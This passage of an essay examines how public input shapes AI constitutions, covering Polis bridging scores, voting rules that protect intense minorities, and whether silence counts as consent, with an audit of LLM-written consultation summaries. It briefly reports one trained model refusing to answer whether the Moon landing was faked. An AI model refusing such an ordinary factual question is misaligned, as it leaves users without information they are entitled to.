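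Gelauff tried to estimate how often the guess is wrong. He predicted each author's vote on their new statement by comparing the author's earlier votes with other people's. If people who voted like the author tended to reject the new statement, he predicted that the author would too. He could make a prediction for 6,980 statements, and for 18.5% of them he predicted disagreement where Polis had recorded agreement.

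This does not mean that 18.5% of authors disagreed with themselves. The predictions are imprecise, and someone who writes a statement has a reason to like it that may not show in their other votes. When Gelauff made the same kind of prediction for the next statement each author voted on, authors were somewhat more favourable to their own. One automatic vote also makes little difference to a statement with a hundred real votes. It matters more when few people have seen the statement, but organisers can remove these votes before calculating the scores.

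### Rankings when most votes are missing

Scores are uncertain when voters don't see every statement, even if nobody passes and the groups are correct. The 38,252 votes average at most about 139 per surviving statement, or 70 from each group if the groups were the same size. Suppose 85% of each group would agree with a statement if everyone saw it. Its true score would be almost exactly at the cut-off, but with 70 randomly chosen voters from each group, the measured score would typically be off by about 0.05. That is twice the gap between the median statement and the cut-off, so chance must have decided whether some statements near the cut-off got in.

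In *The Structure of Bridging* (February 2026), Blair, de Raaij and colleagues tested how well Polis's ranking holds up when votes are missing. They needed data in which every vote was known, so they used two experiments from French presidential elections, in which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. The 2002 experiment had 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 experiment had 2,836 voters and 12 candidates.

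They ranked the candidates using all the votes, then deleted some of the votes and ranked the candidates again. They kept between 5% and 95% of the votes and repeated the test 20 times at each level. In one version they deleted votes at random. In the other they simulated Polis's priorities, so that voters were more likely to "see" some candidates than others.

They also tested two alternative scores that do not sort people into fixed groups. To score a statement, both methods take each of the other statements in turn and split people by whether they approve of it. One method multiplies the scored statement's approval rates on the two sides and gives more weight to even splits. The other, in the version they mainly tested, takes the lower of the two rates. Both then average the results over all the splits.

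With votes deleted at random, both alternatives stayed close to the original ranking, while Polis's ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half of the votes remained. The difference was larger with simulated priorities. When very few votes remained, Polis's ranking was negatively correlated with the original, meaning it tended to put candidates in the wrong order more often than the right one. Blair and colleagues think the likely reason is that Polis's ranking depends on a single sorting of people into groups, which becomes unreliable when most votes are missing. In the publicly archived Polis conversations they used, the median share of possible votes cast was 15.5%, close to the 14% in the 2023 exercise.

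These results may make Polis look worse than it would be with a long list of statements. Blair and colleagues applied its seven-vote threshold, but with 16 candidates, a voter who keeps a quarter of their votes has only four on average. Only about 8% of voters would keep seven or more, so Polis's method would have few voters left to group. A participant who votes on 14% of 275 statements has 38 votes, well above the threshold. Part of the failure in the experiment may therefore come from excluding voters below the threshold rather than from the missing votes themselves.

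The experiment also cannot show how passes affect the ranking, because the French voters could only approve or not approve each candidate. It does not cover people who leave because they dislike what they see.

Polis's grouping of voters can produce odd results even when no votes are missing. In the 2007 data, 47% of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, and he came first under both alternative scores. Polis's method ranked him 11th out of 12 because of the groups its algorithm found. An organiser who wants to know whether a principle has support across divisions should therefore calculate at least one score that does not depend on those groups.

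### Would a different text make a different model?

Changing a few principles matters to users only if it changes the model's answers. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions: one used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, so the two differed far more than would two versions of the public constitution produced under different rules for passes.

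The models nevertheless performed similarly. The public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, and the other model answered 72.4%. People who talked to both found them about equally helpful. The clearest difference was that the public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a social bias test. The improvement was especially large for disability, which the public constitution mentioned and Anthropic's did not.

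Some individual answers differed more. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public constitution's emphasis on objectivity may explain this difference. That emphasis also seems to have made the public model less likely to give opinions on political questions.

Swapping a few borderline principles would therefore probably not have changed the test results much. It could still have mattered to the people those principles were about, as the disability results suggest. For example, a principle about benefit rules might have a large effect on a claimant who cannot understand an official letter without visibly changing an average over thousands of questions.

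The tests may also have understated the effect of the text. Both models were trained on the same prompts, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to them. A principle about benefits has little effect on a model if no training conversation mentions benefits. Anthropic now has Claude generate training conversations that suit its constitution. If that works as intended, each principle has more influence than it did in 2023, and so does the decision to leave one out.

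### Public constitutions since 2023

CIP has since turned the method into a tool that any group can use. *Community Models* describes how members propose principles and vote on them in Polis, and the tool keeps those with high group-aware consensus. An existing model, without retraining, then compares each question with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it.

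The groups that tried it included Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian social media influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners wanted the model to tell people to contact a lawyer before contacting their parole officer, because standard advice could put them at risk. Few outsiders would have thought of this principle, and many participants in a general survey might reasonably have abstained on it.

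CIP explains that a statement fails if one group strongly dissents from it. Under Polis's formula, a statement can also fail because one group mostly passes or hardly votes, and this is a bigger problem in small communities. If two groups of four people all agree with a statement, each group's estimated agreement is 5 ÷ 6, and the two multiply to a score of 0.69, which is below the 2023 cut-off despite unanimous support. Two unanimous groups of five would just clear it. A small community should therefore set its own threshold instead of borrowing one from an exercise with a thousand people.

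Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey never voted on principles, so the researchers didn't have to decide how to score a pass on one. They instead interpreted participants' rankings using their own judgement rather than a formula.

All three communities CIP describes finished their constitutions, but many members did not use the resulting chatbots much. CIP concludes that people can usually get what they want from a personal assistant by changing their instructions, and it now thinks collective constitutions are more useful for systems that an individual cannot adjust, such as a hospital's triage software or a school district's AI tutor. The rule for passes also matters more for these systems, because a patient in a hospital queue cannot add a preferred principle that narrowly missed the cut-off, as a chatbot user can by typing it in as an instruction.

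## What bridging does to small groups that care a great deal

A principle that narrowly misses the cut-off may matter little to most participants and a great deal to a few. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether the slight preference of many people should outweigh the strong preference of a few. He thought that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable when a bare majority cares little and the minority cares a great deal.

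Dahl doubted that any realistic rule could let the minority win in those cases and no others. Casella and Sanchez (2017) list his reasons in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, including the difficulty of observing how strongly people feel and of deciding when to make an exception.

In *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, Kendall and Carey (1968) imagine two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three have only mild preferences, but the fourth, Mr Smith, is exhausted and wants to sit and chat. Letting him have his way seems both fair and prudent, but Kendall and Carey deny that a preference should win just because it is intense. They also doubt that polls asking people how strongly they agree measure intensity usefully.

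Polis doesn't ask participants how strongly they feel. Someone whose safety is at stake and someone slightly annoyed by a principle's wording both press "disagree", and a pass doesn't show strength of feeling either. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that bridging scores based on such votes, including their own, cannot separate how much an issue matters to people from how far apart their opinions are.

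### Forty objectors in a thousand

Suppose a draft principle says the model should tell people on parole to report any problem to their parole officer at once. Forty of the 1,000 participants are former prisoners who know this advice can send someone back to prison. The other 960 think it sounds sensible and agree.

If Polis sorts the participants into two groups of 500 and all the objectors are in one of them, the score is 461/502 × 501/502, or about 0.92. That is far above the 2023 cut-off of 0.723 and close to the highest score in that exercise. Splitting the objectors evenly between the groups barely changes the score. Blocking the principle would take about 139 objectors if they were all in one group, or about 150 if they were evenly split.

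Bridging therefore protects a minority better than a simple majority vote, in which 500 people would have to vote no to defeat the principle. But the result depends only on how many people object and which groups they are in. The principle passes easily despite objections from 40 people who fear prison, though it would fail if 150 people found it mildly irritating.

The 40 former prisoners would have much more influence if the algorithm put them in a smaller group. In a group of 100, with the other 900 participants in a second group, they would lower the score to 0.60, and 28 objectors would be enough to block the principle. But Polis forms at most five groups, and former prisoners may vote like everyone else on privacy, honesty and medical advice, in which case the algorithm will scatter them across groups. To get its own group, a minority has to vote distinctively on many statements, however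 strongly its members feel about one of them.

In practice, most of the 40 would not see the statement. At the 2023 exercise's voting rate of about 14%, only about six of them would vote on it.

Bridging also doesn't help a minority get its own principle adopted. If the 40 propose that the model should suggest calling a lawyer first, and the other 960 pass because they know nothing about parole, the proposal scores close to zero.

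### Multiplying support or taking the minimum

Remesh, another website for collecting opinions, usually uses groups that the organisers define in advance. It scores a statement by the lowest rate of agreement in any group, whereas Polis multiplies the groups' rates together. Blair and colleagues show how the two methods differ, using the example of a group of 70 people, a group of 30 and a statement that 60 people support.

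| Supporters in the group of 70 | Supporters in the group of 30 | Product (Polis) | Minimum (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Polis ranks the statement that everyone in the smaller group supports higher, while Remesh ranks the one with equal rates of support in both groups higher. Each person makes up a larger share of the smaller group, so moving a supporter from the larger group to the smaller one raises the smaller group's rate by more than it lowers the larger group's. For a fixed total number of supporters, Polis's product of the two rates is highest when the same number come from each group, or as close to that as the group sizes allow.

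This seems to favour the minority, but the product also lets strong support in one group make up for weaker support in another. Support of 95% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one gives a product of 0.57, which is higher than the 0.49 from 70% support in both. Scoring by the minimum support in any group reverses that order. An organiser who already knows which minority is at risk should therefore define it as a group and use the minimum.

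Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, ran dialogues on Remesh with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. They scored each statement by its lowest level of agreement across the groups, because they expected unequal numbers from each side and wanted both sides to have equal influence. The process produced ten joint statements, five to world leaders and five to people in the region, and each was supported by at least 84% of the participants on each side. Peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground, so the wider populations might have agreed on much less.

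The minimum support across groups becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. If organisers also divide people by age, gender and religiosity, low support in one small subgroup can rule out a statement. Remesh predicts most votes from the ones people cast, so the low figure may be a wrong prediction. Konya and colleagues reduced this risk by adding statements that did well under a different bridging method, the one X uses to decide which user-written notes to show beneath posts. Participants then voted directly on the final texts.

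### A veto

The most direct remedy is to let the minority block a principle. A veto would protect the 40 former prisoners completely, without requiring them to prove how strongly they feel. But it would also let hold-outs seek unrelated concessions by blocking a text everyone else needs, as critics accuse India of doing at the WTO.

Ray, Eliaz and Razin (2007) modelled a milder version of the problem. A group chooses between two options, and everyone prefers either option to no agreement. Members can push for their favourite or declare themselves neutral, and only they know how much they care. In a large enough group, there is generally a stable pattern of behaviour in which the minority pushes so much harder that it more than makes up for its small numbers. There is always another in which the majority pushes harder, so the model does not predict which side will win.

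One way to limit hold-outs is to ration vetoes. Blair and colleagues cite research on the "proportional veto", which lets larger groups rule out more options. Applied to the 275 statements that survived moderation in 2023, it would let a group of 40, or 4% of the participants, strike out 4% of the statements, or 11. The group would have to choose carefully which statements to veto. But 25 groups of that size could strike out all 275 between them, so an organiser would need a smaller allowance, perhaps one or two vetoes per group.

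A recent variant gives more veto power to people who approve of more options, which weakens habitual objectors. Blair and colleagues considered it for online platforms and found that it does not fit, because any statement could appear alongside its opposite, and everyone who votes consistently would then approve of exactly half.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting makes people pay for influence out of a fixed budget. Each person receives the same number of credits to spread over all the provisions, and the number of votes they cast on a provision is the square root of the credits they spend on it. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) gives the total for an issue as

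votes = √(credits from person 1) + √(credits from person 2) + …

The number of votes a person gets is the square root of the credits they spend. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second costs 3 more and the third 5 more, so the price of an extra vote rises steadily with the number already bought. People keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares three times as much will buy about three times as many votes. According to *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), no other pricing rule has this property. The argument assumes that everyone's extra vote is equally likely to change the result. This is false when voters act strategically, but the paper's results imply that the system still becomes efficient as the group grows.

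Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 credits to spend on 100 provisions. Supporters of the parole principle have no strong feelings about any provision, so they each spend one credit per provision, which gives the principle one vote. Each objector spends all 100 credits on ten votes against it. With 91 objectors, the principle loses 910 votes to 909.

The 40 former prisoners would cast only 400 votes against the others' 960. But they could win if fewer than 400 of the others spent a credit on the principle, which is quite possible for advice about parole.

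The 91 objectors give up all influence over the other 99 provisions, which is the main answer to the objection that people will feign intensity. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) point out in *Who cares?* that in an ordinary survey, nothing stops loyal party members from claiming to feel strongly about everything their party supports. They randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to give their views on ten policies in one of three ways: on a scale from strong opposition to strong support, on that scale plus a question about personal importance, or by quadratic voting with 100 credits. Respondents then had chances to act, for example by donating to a gun control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage.

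The ordinary scale was reasonably good at identifying who cared enough to act. Adding a question about importance helped somewhat, and quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement. A developer that only wants advice could therefore start by adding "How important is this to you?" to its survey. If the answers decided the outcome, people would have more reason to exaggerate, so quadratic voting's limited budget of credits would be more useful.

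A budget only measures how much someone cares about one provision compared with the others on the ballot. If 91 people mildly dislike the parole principle and have no opinion on anything else, they can defeat it as easily as 91 people who fear prison. A worse problem is that people who care about many provisions have to divide their credits among them. Someone with several disabilities might depend on 20 provisions and have only five credits for each, which gives them 2.2 votes per provision. It would take 310 such people to defeat a provision that 91 single-issue voters could defeat.

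Small groups can also help one another. Four groups of 50 people, each opposed to a different provision, would lose if they voted separately, because each would cast 500 votes against 800 from the remaining participants. If all 200 people split their credits equally among the four provisions, they would cast 1,000 votes against each and defeat all four. This may be healthy coalition-building, but the votes would no longer measure how much each person cares about each provision.

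Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019, when more than 100 bills costing over $120 million were competing for $40 million. The year before, each member had voted for 15 bills, and many bills got roughly the same total. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that the new method produced a much clearer ranking, with a bill on equal pay for women at the top. Party leaders still funded some bills that ranked low. The legislator who organised the vote believed that his colleagues had sensibly held back their credits from bills that were sure to get money anyway. If so, a member who spent nothing on a bill may still have cared a great deal about it.

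### Storable votes

Storable votes are simpler. Everyone gets one ordinary vote on each proposal and a bonus vote to add wherever they like. Casella and Sanchez give a formula for the benefit, measured by how much better the results are than tossing a coin. Compared with majority voting, the benefit is multiplied by

(K × average intensity + strongest intensity) ÷ ((K + 1) × average intensity)

where K is the number of proposals and "strongest intensity" is how much a typical voter cares about the proposal that matters most to them. If intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the strongest of four is typically 0.8, so the bonus vote increases the benefit by 12%. With 100 proposals the increase is only 1%. A single bonus vote would therefore do little for a long AI constitution unless it counted for more than an ordinary vote or people voted on the provisions in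 small batches.

The formula assumes that both sides care equally on average, so it may understate the help to a minority that cares more. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, used survey responses from student elections to simulate the effect of a bonus vote. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, there was an 85% to 95% chance that voters as a whole were better off.

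Casella and Sanchez compared the two systems using four propositions on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. They recruited 647 Californians, who divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each mattered. About half then received a bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four ordinary votes or fewer, heavier ones. Neither system changed the outcome of any proposition, so the researchers drew 10,000 simulated electorates from the responses to see how often each system might do so. The table gives averages for the combined sample, using three models of how people might vote.

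| | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | None | 18% | 34% |
| Share of the possible benefit achieved | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Electorates with a minority win in which voters as a whole lost out | None | 14% | 13% |

The differences in average benefit were too small to distinguish from chance. The systems also produced more mistakes when the simulation used the votes people had actually chosen. Among electorates where a minority won, voters as a whole lost out in 28% under storable votes and 36% under quadratic voting. One reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% put everything on a single proposition, although only 24% should have, judging by their own points.

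The next table shows how many objectors, out of 1,000 participants, it would take to defeat a principle that everyone else mildly supports. It assumes that supporters spread their credits or votes evenly and use any bonus vote elsewhere.

| Rule | Objectors needed |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 500 |
| One vote per provision and one bonus vote | 334 |
| Polis score with two equal groups and a cut-off of 0.723 | About 139 to 150 |
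| Quadratic voting with 100 credits | 91 |
| 100 votes that people can pile up freely | 10 |
| Individual veto | 1 |

The square root causes the gap between 91 and 10, and it stops a few single-minded people from controlling the result. Only the last two rules in the table would protect the group of 40, but both would also let any ten people block a principle that everyone else mildly supports.

### Giving each group its share of the principles

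Another approach gives minorities a share of the text instead of the power to block it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of an AI constitution as a multi-winner election, which fills several seats at once. They note that the 2023 exercise offered no formal guarantees. Some multi-winner rules guarantee that a large enough group will have some representation.

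In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues apply this idea to written statements. If 1,000 people choose 95 statements, each statement should represent about 10.5 people. Whenever 11 people would all like some possible statement, at least one of them must be matched with a statement they like as much. The group of 40 former prisoners is larger than that, so the process could not ignore them all, even if nobody else cared about parole.

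The process builds the list one statement at a time. A language model writes a statement that should appeal strongly to enough of the remaining people to fill one share. The process adds it to the list, sets aside the people who like it best, and repeats these steps with everyone else. Because the model can write new statements, a group does not need a member who has already found the right words.

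Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 Americans and produced five statements, then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

This is an impressive summary of public opinion on a divisive subject, but the five statements can contradict one another because each represents different people's views. A model whose constitution gave it five incompatible instructions about abortion would behave unpredictably. Proportional selection works better for compatible principles, such as one about parole and another about benefit rules. It also cannot keep a harmful principle out. For example, the former prisoners could get their line about calling a lawyer into the text without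 being able to keep out the line about parole officers.

### Exemptions

Sometimes the minority doesn't need to change the rule for everyone. People recovering from an eating disorder may want a model not to mention calories unless they ask, while most users find the information helpful. The developer can keep the general principle and let anyone switch it off in their own conversations. Bachmann and colleagues similarly list a system's behaviour during use as one of the things stakeholders' preferences could adjust.

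An exemption places almost no burden on the majority, so it is the best remedy when a principle affects only the person talking to the model. It doesn't help when the harm comes through someone else's conversation. If a small religious group objects to how a model describes its beliefs to outsiders, a setting on its own members' accounts won't change what outsiders are told. Exemptions can also require people to reveal private information, such as an illness or a criminal record, to the company that runs the model.

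### When the minority wants something harmful

A minority can feel just as strongly about a cruel demand as about a reasonable one. If 91 people want a model to help them track down former partners, quadratic voting would let them defeat a provision against such help, as long as everyone else spread their credits evenly. Proportional selection might give them a principle of their own. Kendall and Carey's objection applies here, because wanting something strongly is not evidence that granting it would be right.

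The other participants could move their credits to defend the provision, but only if they saw the attack coming. A more reliable safeguard is to keep some protections out of the vote, as *Living constitutions* does with hard limits and commitments grounded in human rights. The organiser could also make it easier for a minority to block a principle that burdens its own members than to impose one on other people, a rule that would protect the former prisoners but not the 91.

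Someone would still have to judge who bears the burden. Opponents of abortion may say that a neutral model makes them complicit in a wrong, and women seeking an abortion may say that a model that argues against abortion harms them. Both groups care intensely, so measuring intensity does not settle which one bears the burden. Asking each side for its reasons and answering them, as standards bodies do, at least shows whether a group fears for its own members or wants to control others.

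### Minorities that stay silent

All these remedies require a member of the minority to cast the veto, spend the credits, place the bonus vote, describe the opinion or ask for the exemption. Even people who care a great deal may stay silent. Former prisoners, for example, may distrust the organisers or fear that a parole officer will read what they write.

A better voting rule can help somewhat by giving small groups more reason to vote. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) studies a system for filling several seats in which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can give them all to one candidate. American courts have recommended it as a remedy for minorities that rarely win seats. In theory, it should raise the minority's turnout relative to the majority's, because a small group that concentrates its votes has a real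 chance of winning a seat. A laboratory experiment in which voting was costly strongly supported this prediction.

No voting rule can help people who are missing from the sample. If a group makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including none of its members. Bachmann and colleagues accept that formal methods cannot replace finding marginalised people and giving them influence, and suggest that advocacy organisations or regulators could represent the public on technical questions. An advocacy organisation may be easier to reach than the group's members, but some of the people it claims to represent may disagree with it and never say so. An organiser could also invite extra people from groups that a principle is likely to affect and ask them about it directly, instead of waiting for Polis to show it to them.

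## Whether the absence of objection makes an AI constitution legitimate

A developer that never hears from a small minority may finish its consultation with no objections on record. It could describe that result in three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

| What the developer claims | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| "We asked people" | Who received an invitation, and which questions or text they saw |
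| "Nobody objected" | That people knew what they could object to and had a practical way to do so, and that someone kept a record |
| "People accept the result" | What people think of the final text, especially those who wanted something else |

A developer can ask a thousand people for their views without showing them the final text, so asking does not establish that nobody objects to it. People can also accept a result they objected to, as most voters do when their party loses an election.

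A rule is legitimate only if people have good reason to accept it. Their acceptance alone does not show that they have good reason, because they may have a false idea of how the rule came about.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have claimed

Anthropic makes only modest claims for its current constitution. When Anthropic published it in January 2026, the company said it had sought feedback from "various external experts" and from earlier Claude models. It expected to keep consulting specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and theology, and hoped that an outside community would form to critique such documents. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic thanks 16 outside commenters by name, including a bishop and a priest. If Anthropic, its business customers and individual users want different things from Claude on a matter of safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have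 the final say.

On the web page that introduces *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says the document describes "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". This is a claim about what the company wants, so it would be true even if most people disliked the text. Anthropic let members of the public vote on principles in 2023, but it does not present the 2026 document as the result of a vote. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the constitution's significance will depend partly on which outsiders may help shape it.

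Anthropic has also gathered opinions on a much larger scale. In March 2026 it reported that nearly 81,000 Claude.ai users had described how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. According to the page of its *Societal Impacts* team, the company uses the team's findings to change Claude's behaviour. These users chose to reply and were asked about AI in general, so their answers don't show whether they would approve of any particular passage in the constitution.

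Anthropic also wants to know whether Claude itself disagrees with the constitution after reflection, and it treats the kind of consent Claude has given to its role as an open question. Silence from Claude would be especially hard to interpret, because Anthropic trains Claude to hold the values that the constitution describes.

OpenAI claims more for its Model Spec. In February 2025 it wrote that it wanted to consider "much more broad public input" in future. That August it announced that the people it surveyed "largely agree with the Spec". In March 2026 it said it had made many changes in response to public feedback, collected through forms, published critiques and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". In the same post it wrote that "real consensus is often possible", but it was referring to the staff who write and review the text.

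None of these statements is a claim that the public consented. The closest is "largely agree with the Spec", but the participants ranked sample answers, not the Spec itself. OpenAI had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time on average. OpenAI warns that another model might interpret the Spec differently. It also notes that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

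*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) describes an Indian law that requires the consent of 80% of affected families for some land acquisitions for private companies. A family that does not reply therefore counts against the acquisition. OpenAI's 80% figure measures how often two sets of rankings matched among about a thousand people, not whether they consented, and it leaves out everyone else who uses its models.

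### Could silence count as consent to the Model Spec?

Simmons's tests for tacit consent can help assess what anyone could infer from silence about the changes that came from OpenAI's survey. The survey is a good case for these tests because the company has described the process in detail and lists its weaknesses.

| Question | The participants (about 1,000) | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew? | They knew they were judging sample answers, but did not see the proposed changes | Anyone could read the published Spec, though most users probably never have |
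| Who could object? | They could rank an answer last and explain why | Anyone could send feedback, but OpenAI announced the changes after deciding on them |
| At what cost? | Reading some English and writing reasons, in their own language if they preferred | Finding and reading a long document first |
| With what effect? | Staff could adopt, defer or set aside what they asked for | The same |

The participants' silence fails the test of awareness, because someone who preferred a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory could not have known which general rule OpenAI would derive from that choice. The company tried two ways of deriving rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed the changes, and an AI model judged whether the participants'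 written reasons supported, contradicted or did not address each one.

Keeping "did not comment" separate from "supported" is good practice because it avoids counting silence as approval. But OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also says that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". Simmons would let an organiser fix this by asking participants afterwards. OpenAI could have sent each proposed change to the same thousand people and asked for a yes, a no or no opinion.

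The burden of objecting is a smaller problem. Participants could easily criticise an answer, and nothing in the design would have punished them for it. Other users can change some of a model's default behaviour or switch to a competitor's product, which is much easier than leaving a country. But a person whose benefits office uses the model cannot switch, and even when leaving is easy, staying doesn't show consent from people who don't know that the rules have changed.

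Objections had limited effect. OpenAI says it is less likely to change a rule the higher it ranks in the Spec, where the highest-ranking rules override instructions from users and developers. One of its reasons is that participants judged one answer at a time and did not have to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would allow someone to run mass political persuasion. Such reasons may justify leaving the decision with the company.

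Silence about the changes therefore cannot count as consent from the participants or from other users. The survey supports only the claim that OpenAI asked people what they wanted and took their replies into account.

### Objections that disappear in the summary

If a published report mentions no objections, that doesn't show that nobody objected. In 2025 the Canadian government held a consultation on its national AI strategy, and 11,383 people gave more than 64,600 responses to its 26 questions. Officials used several language models to classify the responses, with people checking the work at several stages, and drew on the results when writing the official report.

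Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared two parts of that report with what people had written. One part covered education and skills, with 2,496 usable English responses, and the other covered safety and public trust, with 2,757. The official summary of each topic was six sentences long.

Mahajan used software that converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A participant's coverage score is the similarity between their response and whichever summary sentence is closest to it:

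coverage = highest of (similarity to sentence 1, …, similarity to sentence 6)

A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and the average was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. Mahajan classed people as effectively excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average for their topic, which meant below 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust. By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust.

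These two percentages are less informative than they look, because about 16% of scores in any bell curve fall more than one standard deviation below the average. Even an excellent summary could produce a similar figure. It is more useful to know who the excluded people were. Mahajan sorted the responses into clusters by similarity, and a language model read ten typical responses from each cluster and gave the cluster a name.

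| Topic | Cluster | People | Effectively excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
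| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

On each of the two topics, the three worst-covered clusters contain about 95% of the excluded participants. Four of those six clusters are plainly critical of AI, with exclusion rates from 33% to 88%. Officials who had read only the summaries would have had little idea that nearly 200 people had questioned whether anyone could hold technology companies to account.

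The pattern is more mixed than Mahajan's conclusion that the summaries systematically left out dissent. The summary on education covered the sceptics in the fourth row almost completely. The trust responses included another sceptical cluster of 415 people, and the published totals imply that at most about 2% of them were excluded. One of the six sentences on trust reports both strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation. Two of the badly covered clusters, on holistic education and on transparency, do not seem hostile to AI. The summaries apparently included doubts that fitted the questions officials had asked and left out many of the responses that rejected the premise of those questions.

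The measure has other limits, several of which Mahajan acknowledges. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the similarity score is only moderate, even though the summary has not ignored the point. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. Individual participants ranked somewhat differently under two other embedding models, but the same clusters fared badly. The audit also left out French responses and had no data on participants' age, income or background.

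Scores also varied with writing style. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than otherwise similar ones, and responses in direct, demanding language scored about 0.02 higher. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 were excluded on both, nearly three times as many as expected by chance. Some people may write in a way that tends to be left out of summaries, but the pattern could also reflect their views, since a person who rejects AI altogether would probably say so on both topics.

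Mahajan also compared the official summaries with 2,000 fake ones, each made of six participants' responses picked at random. The fake summaries had higher average coverage (0.57 against 0.51 on education and 0.58 against 0.53 on trust), partly because participants write more like one another than like civil servants. The gap is about two standard deviations, which would occur by chance about 2% of the time on a bell curve. This is weaker evidence than Mahajan's reported probability of under 0.1%.

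Mahajan also calls the summaries inconsistent with good-faith compression because they include only 13% to 18% of the key phrases in the responses. This argument is unconvincing because there were more than 2,200 distinct phrases on each topic, and six sentences could not have included most of them.

Even with these reservations, the audit shows that a summary can make dissenters appear silent, a problem no voting rule would reveal. People in the worst-covered clusters took part, objected and explained why, but a reader of the summary would think they had said nothing. There is a similar risk whenever a developer uses an AI model to condense thousands of comments into a few proposed principles.

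### Do people who lose accept the result?

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they did not get their way. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested whether software could increase it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online research platform, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers.

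The researchers formed four groups by varying whether participants first took part in a 45-minute voice interview with an AI system about their lives and views on work, and whether they saw a map of other people's predicted support for each proposal. Participants who saw the map could click on it to hear recordings of those people describing their experiences.

| | Saw the map | Did not see the map |
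|---|---|---|
| Did the interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| No interview | 44 people | 47 people |

The researchers staged the results so that every participant lost every vote. They told supporters of the higher minimum wage that the proposal had failed and opponents that it had passed. For participants who saw the map, they selected profiles whose average support matched the staged result.

They measured how fair people thought the process was by asking whether they trusted the decision, understood how it came about, felt heard and were willing to comply. Among people who had not done the interview, the map raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding by 0.77. The increase in trust means that a typical person who saw the map trusted the decision more than roughly three-quarters of those who did not see it did.

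The effect on willingness to comply was about half as large, at 0.34 standard deviations, and the effect on feeling heard was 0.29. Chance could plausibly explain both estimates (p = 0.06). The map did not measurably change what people thought of the proposals, so it mainly increased trust in decisions they still opposed.

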